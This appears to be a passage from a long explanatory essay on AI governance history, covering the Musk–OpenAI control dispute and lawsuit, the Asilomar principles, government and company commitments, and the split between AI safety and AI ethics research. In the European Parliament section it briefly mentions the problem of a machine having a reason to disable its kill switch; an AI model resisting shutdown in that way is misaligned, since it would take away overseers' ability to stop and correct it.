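On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he could appoint four members and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. His four seats would shrink from a majority to a quarter if the board reached sixteen members, the largest size he mentioned, so the safeguard depended on his willingness to let new members in.

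In an email of 20 September, included in Internal Tech Emails, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create one. For the same reason, they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. He had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but absolute control had seemed extremely important to him in the negotiations. They also rejected his assurance that they could always leave, because a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. They did not fully trust Altman either. His reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and they asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation.

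Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and that they could either leave and do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. The next day Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In January 2018 Musk judged that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and the following day he endorsed a proposal to attach it to Tesla. He left the board in February. By the end of the year he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without a dramatic change at 0 percent, and concluded that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis", according to an exhibit listed by The Tech Emails Files.

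In March 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would belong to the non-profit, which kept control of the company. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, which was the case the founders had in mind. Microsoft invested a billion dollars that July.

In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep the company running if it did, which is close to what Sutskever and Brockman had predicted in 2017. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit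 company with a stated social purpose, and dropped the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit can still appoint the directors, but it owns only about a quarter of the shares.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's original mission. He began with 26 claims, but only two remained after he dropped his accusations of fraud on the eve of the trial, according to Mekelburg and Burnson (2026). He asked for more than $100 billion, payable to OpenAI's non-profit, and for the removal of Altman and Brockman.

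Musk said in court that AI would be safe only if nobody seeking to profit from it was in charge of building it, though he acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*). OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, and that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*).

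The emails give each side some support. Musk had been willing to accept a for-profit company if he controlled it, so he was not simply objecting to profit. But he had also told the others to keep OpenAI a non-profit or leave, and Altman had replied that he welcomed the non-profit structure, eighteen months before OpenAI set up its for-profit arm.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The deadlines depended on when the alleged harm had occurred, with cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 for the different claims (International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026)). The jurors answered only the questions about time limits on the verdict form, as The Decoder (2026) reported, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted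 its finding and dismissed the claims. She had also made clear that she did not want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*).

Musk promised to appeal. Because parts of the case were still open, he first needed the judge to issue a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which he requested on 19 May. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal analysis written in or after August, found that she had not issued that judgment and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he intended to appeal. Some headlines about an appeal by Musk's side concern a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

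The remaining claims concern competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI discouraged its investors from backing rivals and made exclusive deals with Microsoft for technology and computing power. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, and in July she appointed a retired federal judge as mediator to seek a settlement (NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*). In March 2027, a Texas jury is due to hear a separate case alleging that OpenAI's arrangement with Apple shut out other chatbots. Competition law can deal with exclusive contracts, but it was not written to address the fear that led to OpenAI's founding, which was that one laboratory might win by building AGI first.

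### Did fear of a race start one?

Some critics blame the safety movement for the race it warned about, and they have good evidence that safety concerns helped to create competitors. In an email of May 2015, Altman argued for a new laboratory because Google might otherwise develop powerful AI first. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, largely to influence its approach to safety, and received a seat on the board. In 2021 several OpenAI leaders left and founded Anthropic, partly to put more weight on safety. Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, appealed to people who did not trust the existing laboratories, as OpenAI and Anthropic had.

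Altman himself made a version of this claim in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the earliest to warn about superintelligence, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, and as head of OpenAI he benefits from sharing the responsibility. But DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

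The competition also raised researchers' pay immediately. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's researchers. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. Seven years later, ChatGPT's success alarmed Google's management. Google had largely kept LaMDA, a similar chatbot it had developed, from the public, but it released a competing product within months.

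The usual reply is that companies would have raced to build powerful AI anyway. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for Geoffrey Hinton's small company in December 2012, weeks after its network had won the ImageNet contest. Facebook hired Yann LeCun a year later. These companies wanted better search, advertising and speech recognition, and they didn't need warnings about AI to make them invest in it. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Computers were also getting cheaper. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that progress came mainly from computing power and data. If he was right, any rich company could have made much of the same progress a little later.

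That reply is convincing about deep learning in general but weaker about AGI. In the mid-2010s most companies were paying for useful products, while DeepMind and later OpenAI openly aimed at general intelligence, and many of their early supporters thought it was both possible and dangerous. Safety fears had helped DeepMind get started, so its sale to Google does not show that the race was independent of them.

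Safety concerns may also have changed the timing but not the outcome. If OpenAI had never existed, Google might have kept its chatbots private for another year or two, and researchers would have had more time before the public and investors rushed in. They would also have had fewer capable models to study, and one company would have had a larger lead. Nobody can measure the difference, and the people best placed to judge it mostly work for laboratories whose existence is in question, which gives them a stake in the answer.

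Another weakness of the argument that AI is coming anyway is that acting on it helps make it true. Every founder who joined because the others would not stop gave the others another reason to continue. After the verdict, the law professor Carl Tobias told the Associated Press that AI was likely to continue "even if it isn't OpenAI". By 2026 that was plainly right, since Google, Anthropic and Musk's own company would have carried on. But Anthropic and Musk's company did not exist in May 2015, when Altman first made the same assumption.

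## What did companies and governments promise?

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had tried to constrain their own laboratories with boards and charters. Governments and the large technology companies took their first official positions between September 2016 and February 2017, and almost all their promises were voluntary.

The earliest was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Eric Horvitz had helped start the study, which was modelled on the AAAI panel he convened in 2008–09. Seventeen experts, including the sceptic Oren Etzioni, considered how AI would change a typical North American city by 2030, leaving out military uses. Grosz and Stone explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that the report was meant to start conversations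 about how society should shape the technology.

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to study good practice. The White House and the Science and Technology Committee of the British House of Commons both published reports on 12 October. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, calls the White House documents the first American policy guidance specifically about AI. The European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics on 16 February 2017.

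### Answers to the fear of losing control

The Stanford panel found no reason to consider AI an imminent threat to humankind, because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to do so soon. The panel also said that each application took years of specialised work, which is no longer true of many tasks that language models can do. But it overestimated progress on self-driving vehicles, which it expected to be common soon.

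The White House responded with the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which drew on five public workshops and 161 written comments. The council thought general AI was at least decades away and that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its main argument was that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not those worries were justified: address existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on more capable systems.

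This is a good argument for measures that help whether or not the danger is real, such as funding safety research, but not for measures that are worthwhile only if it is real, such as limiting how fast companies develop their most capable systems. Much of the disagreement in 2026 is about the second kind.

The council hedged by asking officials to watch for signs that general AI was approaching. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three:

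- a single system handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the routine cleaning in a house;
- a single method replaces several that researchers had used for different problems;
- a model that has learned to translate English into Spanish can use that knowledge to learn Chinese–French translation, or Russian poetry, much faster.

Language models have since made considerable progress towards the second and third milestones. The council wanted companies to tell the government when one was near, and warned that competition might make laboratories more secretive. It also reprinted the five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", less than four months after the paper came out.

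The European Parliament interpreted control more literally. In its resolution, it treated Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as rules for designers and included a model licence under which designers should build "kill switches" into robots. Parliament did not address how to keep a machine from having a reason to disable its switch, a problem that researchers in Berkeley and Oxford were studying.

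### Answers to unfair decisions

Officials were more definite about unfairness because they could cite cases. The White House council described the COMPAS scores and the Google Photos labels. It also used an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to show that a system can discriminate even when its developers are unprejudiced and its data accurately represent the population.

In Hardt's example, a program learns to detect false names on an online service. Invented names are often unusual, so the program learns to flag any first name that occurs only once. Suppose 9,800 genuine users come from the majority population and 200 from a small ethnic group with its own first names. If 1 percent of the majority and 30 percent of the minority have a unique first name, the program wrongly flags 98 people from the majority and 60 from the minority. The minority then makes up 2 percent of the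 genuine users but 38 percent of those wrongly flagged.

Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told the council that the best protection for the time being was to list possible bad outcomes and test for each one. Such testing would have caught the Google Photos labels only if somebody had thought of them in advance.

Outsiders may think of failures that a company misses. In *AI Policy, Now and in the Future*, a chapter of Stanford's AI100 report, the panel pointed out that American laws on computer fraud and copy protection left it unclear whether academics and journalists could legally take a company's system apart to examine it. The panel wanted the government to remove such obstacles, hire more people who understood AI, and spend more on research into its social effects.

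Members of the public who wrote to the White House went further. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre that analysed the comments, found that worries about discrimination and inequality prompted the calls for the strictest rules. Some respondents wanted ethics bodies to oversee algorithms, or the government to punish companies whose software harmed protected groups.

### Asilomar, January 2017

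The Future of Life Institute had followed its Puerto Rico letter with grants. In January 2017 it tried to get researchers to agree on principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. The institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Nick Bostrom, as well as Etzioni and Kate Crawford, who had criticised the field's priorities.

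The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes several rounds of drafting. The organisers collected opinions from earlier reports on AI, reduced them to a list of principles, and revised the list after surveying the participants. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles again, sometimes producing competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked everyone which versions they supported and kept those that at least 90 percent accepted, which left 23 principles.

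A 90 percent threshold allows slightly more than a tenth of the participants, or 16 people out of 150, to block any principle. This favours wording that hardly anyone can object to, which helps to explain why Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who had criticised OpenAI's openness, called most of the principles "generic platitudes", although he heard that the discussion at some tables nearly came to blows (Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, 2017). Patrick Lin, a philosopher who also attended, told Gizmodo that the participants were setting standards for a field with "no cohesive identity" (Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*).

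The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives the full text. These are the ones that matter most for later policy.

| Principle | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5, race avoidance | Teams cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety | Who sets the standard, and what happens to a team that ignores it |
| 14 and 15, shared benefit and prosperity | AI helps as many people as possible, and everyone shares the wealth | How to share the wealth, for example through taxes or ownership |
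| 16, human control | People choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI | Which people choose, and whether they may delegate everything |
| 22, self-improvement | Strict controls apply to systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly | What counts as strict, and who checks |

Principle 14 repeats the exact words of an earlier promise by the Partnership on AI, that AI would "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Principle 4, on a culture of cooperation and trust among researchers, closely resembles another of the Partnership's commitments. The organisers had reviewed earlier documents, so they probably copied both.

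The agreed text also hid the signatories' disagreement about the danger. In Principle 19, they agreed to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld of the University of Washington signed the principles and agreed with this one as a scientist, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He worried much more about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI. Alexander thought the conference had made safety research respectable by showing researchers that their colleagues approved of it, whether or not they really agreed.

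About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people signed. Belfield counts over a dozen sets of principles from other groups. AI100 reported in 2021 that more than 60 countries had started national AI initiatives since its first report.

### Why almost all of it was voluntary

Most of the people making these promises could not make law. The Stanford panel could only advise. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, including a European agency for robotics, a register of advanced robots and compulsory insurance. It passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, but only the European Commission can propose EU laws. Members also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts criticised the idea in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission did not pursue it.

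Others who could regulate, or ask for regulation, preferred to wait, partly because they did not know what to regulate. Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* quotes the Stanford panel's view that rules for AI in general would be misguided, because the term has no clear definition and the risks vary from one use to another. The article is not independent support for the panel, since Etzioni co-wrote it. But most commenters to the White House also thought broad regulation "inadvisable at this time" and preferred to adapt existing rules, such as those for cars, as AI entered each industry.

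The Stanford panel feared that badly written rules could also reduce safety. AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* cites a comparison of privacy laws in the United States and four European countries. In Spain and France, which had detailed rules, companies concentrated on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany set broader goals, required openness and enforced both, and companies there hired privacy specialists and adapted as technology changed. These findings support flexible laws with real enforcement, rather than no law. Deirdre Mulligan, who co-wrote the comparison, sat on the committee that oversaw the Stanford study.

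The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued that officials should avoid talk of doomsday and wait to intervene until the prospect of harm became realistic enough. This works if harm develops slowly and people can undo it. In 1980 David Collingridge had described the problem with waiting to control any technology. Early on, people do not know what the harm will be, and by the time they do, the technology is too well established to change easily.

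Some participants at Asilomar doubted voluntary restraint because they expected teams in a close race to superintelligence to skip safety tests. Alexander concluded that countries needed domestic regulation and international cooperation, and noted that the participants had few contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, by a signatory of the 2015 letter on weapons, objects that if companies keep their systems secret, the public has to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and interpret them reasonably.

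The Commons committee thought it was too soon for industry-wide rules, but wanted a standing commission on AI to begin scrutiny at once.

The Partnership on AI was a test of what companies would do without a legal requirement. Its founders said they did not intend to lobby governments. It grew to over 90 companies and non-profits. In 2020 the digital-rights group Access Now left, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes. Access Now was not an impartial judge, since it had quit, but members could ignore any recommendation they disliked.

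In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) compare the 2017 conference with its 1970s predecessor at Asilomar. Biologists paused some of their experiments before the earlier meeting, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned their proposals into conditions for funding. Nobody paused in 2017, and companies paid for much of the leading AI research themselves, so no government agency had the same control over it through funding. Blue and Hogan object to both conferences because invited experts decided what the public should worry about. This is a fair criticism of the guest list, but they are less convincing when they suggest that the 2017 programme was partly about avoiding regulation, since one session they quote was about updating laws and treaties.

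### Company self-restraint

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to test its models for dangerous abilities and to pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It now publishes safety plans and risk reports.

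The promise to pause therefore no longer holds in a close race, where the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests it would be needed most. Max Tegmark, who had helped organise the conference that produced the voluntary principles, said three days later that people's safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He was commenting on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and wanted lawmakers to enact such limits.

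Anthropic's policy descends from the 1975 Asilomar conference. Its "AI safety levels" are loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, which grew out of the containment rules of 1976. Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, attended the 2017 Asilomar conference. So did Paul Christiano, whose organisation's evaluation team, now METR, advised Anthropic on the first version of the policy. This shows that the same people kept working on the problem, but not that the 2017 principles influenced the policy.

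### Avoiding a race

OpenAI made the most striking promise not to race in its charter of April 2018. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but the charter leaves the details to each case. The promise closely resembles Asilomar principle 5, and Altman had been at the Asilomar conference, but OpenAI's founders had worried about races since 2015 and could have reached the idea without the principles.

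In a letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Blue and Hogan note that the letter cites the Asilomar principles and quotes principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with enough care. More than 31,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. In September 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

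The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" shares the aim of principle 5, but that alone doesn't show that it grew out of the principle, since anyone who fears a race might propose slowing it. Amodei gave his essay that September a similar title, "We Must Pace the Frontier." He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate its pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). A company can let evaluators in on its own, but coordinating the pace requires an agreement with its competitors, which could break competition law.

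### Outside scrutiny

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that no court can enforce it. Amodei, Altman and Musk, whose companies signed, had taken part in the Asilomar conference.

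The accord resembles Asilomar principles 7 and 8, under which people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and a competent authority should be able to audit the explanation when a system helps decide a court case. But companies have long used outside auditors for their accounts, so the idea of using them for AI could have arisen without Asilomar. The accord also differs from the Stanford panel's 2016 recommendation, because an auditor works with the company's permission and the panel wanted researchers and journalists to be free to examine systems without it.

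States have tried to require scrutiny. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the most expensive models, but the governor vetoed it. A milder California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, including how they use outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with developers required to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

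California also provides the clearest case of a legislature using the Asilomar text. *California ACR 96* (2023) describes the conference and reproduces all 23 principles, which a 2018 resolution had endorsed. Such resolutions create no duties for companies, although SB 53 does. Its provisions on outside assessors resemble the principles, but that resemblance and a resolution from the same legislature do not prove a connection.

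### Binding rules in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the best-documented link to the promises of 2016–17. In 2018 Luciano Floridi and colleagues compared six sets of ethical principles, including those from Asilomar and the Partnership on AI, and reduced them to a shorter list. The European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts, including Floridi, which cited that work in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Belfield reported in 2020 that the EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had strongly indicated that future rules would build on the group's work, and the AI Act's preamble refers to the guidelines. But each document also had many other sources, especially European law on fundamental rights, so any one Asilomar principle had little influence.

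The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no specific duties for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Future of Life Institute urged the EU to add such duties that year, and the success of ChatGPT made the omission hard to defend. Bengio, another Asilomar participant, later helped lead the drafting of a code of practice that explains how companies can comply. The institute's lobbying directly links these rules to the people behind the principles, but many governments and members of parliament would probably have wanted such rules after ChatGPT anyway.

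Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible dangers, much as principle 22 does, but the principle has no numerical threshold and no authority to check whether companies comply.

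In July 2026 the EU postponed its binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These uses include hiring and criminal justice, where critics had by 2016 found unfair decisions. The Commission can already act against the makers of the most powerful models, but people rejected for a job by an algorithm will have to wait for the AI Act's protections.

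## Why did AI safety and AI ethics become separate fields?

In January 2015, Russell and colleagues listed lost jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and loss of control in a single research agenda. The agenda had no heading for unfair decisions by learned systems, which became the central subject of AI ethics, so it connected ethics and safety less closely than this list suggests. Within a few years, researchers who studied unfair decisions and those who studied loss of control had different meetings and funders, and often a low opinion of each other.

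Researchers who studied fairness in machine learning had already begun to organise. In December 2014, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. It took place at the NIPS conference, where other researchers discussed Elon Musk's warnings about AI over dinner. The Puerto Rico meeting on AI safety followed three weeks later.

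### The criticism of 2016

In June 2016, the month "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research criticised the field's priorities in a New York Times article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom, which had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", by which she meant discrimination at work, at home and in the courts. She observed that the loudest voices in the debate were "affluent white men", and argued that the biggest threat to them might be a machine that became an "apex predator", while people who already faced bias were in danger now.

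Crawford made two claims, one about which problems were urgent and one about who got to decide. The second claim could be true even if superintelligence were a serious danger.

On 7 July she and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group, chaired a symposium in New York called AI Now (NYU Law, *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*, 2016). About 100 experts spent a day discussing inequality, labour, health care and ethics before a public evening session, according to the AI Now Institute. The organisers' report recommended involving marginalised people in the oversight of AI, recruiting a more diverse group of researchers, and changing American law so that outsiders could audit AI systems (Boing Boing, 2016). The symposium led to a permanent institute at New York University, launched in November 2017. The institute's report that autumn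 called for core public institutions, such as criminal courts, to stop using "black box" predictive systems (AI Now Institute, 2017).

Crawford and Calo (2016) made the fullest version of the argument in *Nature* that October, in an article called "There is a blind spot in AI research". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had signed the open letter of January 2015. He and Crawford pointed out that hospitals and courts already used AI, but that nobody had an agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people. They described three existing responses and found each one useful but insufficient:

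- Companies "deploy and comply", which often means releasing a product and fixing it after complaints, as Google did with its photo labels.
- Designers ask future users about their values, but usually assume that somebody will build the system anyway.
- Commentators discuss thought experiments, such as a superintelligence that takes over or a driverless car that must choose whom to hit.

Crawford and Calo proposed a fourth approach, "social-systems analysis", in which researchers consider everyone a system affects, from its conception to its regulation. They applied it to a Chicago police program that identified people likely to be involved in shootings. A study had found that the program made those people more likely to become police targets but did not reduce crime. Researchers using the approach would examine the history of the police data, consult the neighbourhood, and ask whether the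 police used similar methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct. For the pneumonia program that misjudged patients with asthma, they would look at the hospital guidelines and insurance rules that had shaped the records.

Crawford and Calo argue persuasively that little was known about the effects of deployed systems, but they do not show that concern about superintelligence caused this ignorance. Without that concern, the money might have gone to faster chips rather than to studying those effects. Their account of safety research is also thin. They cite Google's proposed "red button", the subject of Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruption, as an example of companies complying with public pressure, and they do not mention "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

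### The safety researchers' reply

Seth Baum, who studied catastrophic risks, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people could sensibly debate whether near-term or long-term AI deserved more attention if the two were fundamentally distinct, but he doubted that they were (Baum, 2016). The Future of Life Institute (2018) called the choice between them a "false dichotomy" and cited research on interpretability and adversarial examples as work that helps with both. It also complained about "status contests" over whose issue was better.

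Others defended giving the distant danger special treatment. Dafoe and Russell argued in November 2016 that deploying a system more intelligent than the people who set its goals might be irreversible. Max Tegmark said in 2023 that other issues would no longer matter once everybody was extinct. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody has to choose. If extinction outweighs everything else, a funder with a limited budget should favor work on preventing it, which is what Crawford had objected to.

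In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021), Scott Alexander offered a more general defence. He argued that related worries tend to support each other and unrelated ones hardly compete, so one issue distracts from another only in a narrow middle range, where the two draw on the same resources but don't naturally support each other. He doubted that near-term and long-term AI risks fall in that range.

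Experiments have since supported him as far as the public is concerned. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. However, the experiments did not test how funders and officials behave, and a grant or a place on a government panel can go to only one applicant.

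### Two ways of studying the same failure

Differences in training were probably the main initial cause of the split, because they existed before the funding and the institutes. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces AI safety to fears of extinction and to game theory and economics, and fairness research to data mining, anti-discrimination law and investigations such as ProPublica's. Researchers in the two fields therefore had different ideas of what a good result looked like.

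*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) warns against taking the fields' names too seriously, since nearly everyone wants AI to be both safe and fair. A safety researcher typically treats human preferences as unknown quantities that a machine can learn by watching people, which avoids having to say which values matter. A fairness researcher starts with a standard that an institution already uses, such as equal treatment of loan applicants, and tries to translate it into an algorithm. This requires lawyers and historians, because the standard is often vague or disputed.

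A case from American health care shows how closely the subjects can overlap. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

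The designers had chosen the wrong objective, a problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes. The program also turned past discrimination into new discrimination, which is a central concern of AI ethics. A safety researcher might stop after finding a better measure than cost, while an ethics researcher would also want to know why hospitals spent less on Black patients.

### Conferences, money and invitations

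The fairness workshops grew into a separate conference, now called FAccT, which was established in 2017 and first held in February 2018. It accepted work from law and the social sciences as well as computer science. AI safety still had no independent conference in 2021, according to Dean and colleagues. Its researchers met at workshops within the large machine learning conferences and at talks in laboratories such as OpenAI. The two groups therefore had different reviewers, who rewarded different kinds of evidence, although an annual conference on AI, ethics and society has accepted papers from both since 2018. Separate meetings cannot have been the original cause of the split, because people had to want them before they organised them.

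The two fields also had different funders, though both had wealthy supporters at the start. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the investor Reid Hoffman and others created a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Two months later Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money or effort will do the most good. Its members favour problems that are large, solvable and neglected by others, so the attention that Crawford and ProPublica drew to biased software made it a less obvious choice for them. Many also count the interests of future generations. If an action lowers the chance of human extinction by Δp, the expected number of lives saved is

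N · Δp

where N is the number of people who would otherwise die or never be born. With 8 billion people alive and a reduction of one in a million, the answer is 8,000. If N includes 100 times as many future people, it is about 800,000 more. Very few projects on biased software could compete with that, but nobody can measure Δp, so the result depends on a guess.

Effective altruism gave safety researchers jobs, grants and a moral reason to specialise. In August 2015 effective altruists held a conference at Google's headquarters where Musk, Bostrom and Russell discussed AI risk together. But the first fairness workshop took place before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant, so the movement's money can explain why the gap between the two fields lasted and widened, but not how it began.

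The effect of who was invited is harder to measure. The organisers in Puerto Rico and Asilomar invited people from outside AI safety, including Crawford in 2017, but people who join after a meeting's theme is set have less influence than those who choose it. AI Now set its own agenda, and its *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018) describes it as one of the few AI institutes in the world led by women. Crawford's claim that personal experience influences what people fear is plausible, but nobody ran a comparison to test it, such as giving the 2015 grant money to a different group and seeing what they funded.

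### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, December 2025) was the first large statistical study of the gap between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety terms and as pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms. The two groups were almost equal in size, and only 9.5 percent of papers matched both kinds of terms.

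They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. By their count, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors of the same type. Five or fewer links connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random.

The gap is probably real, but these figures exaggerate it. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the terms in their papers, so a joint paper counts towards every co-author's label. If Ana has written only about fairness and Ben only about reward hacking, writing a paper together makes at least one of them a mixed author. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can therefore never appear as collaborators, no matter how often the two fields work together. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it breaks the connection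 between authors and their papers. Roytburg and Miller also found that 51 percent of authors with two or more papers were mixed, which doesn't suggest two isolated communities.

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields. When the field labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9 percent, so most of this dependence reflects the network as a whole, where a few people write a great many papers.

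Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whose work. A safety researcher may learn a lot from fairness papers without meeting the people who wrote them. A lack of joint papers doesn't show why two people don't work together either, since they may disagree, use different methods or work in different buildings.

### What the papers are about

For *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. The models classified 2,182 papers as mainly about safety and 4,226 as mainly about ethics.

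| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers, 2020 | 0.5 percent | about 5 percent |
| Share of all papers, 2025 | 6.4 percent | 6.0 percent |
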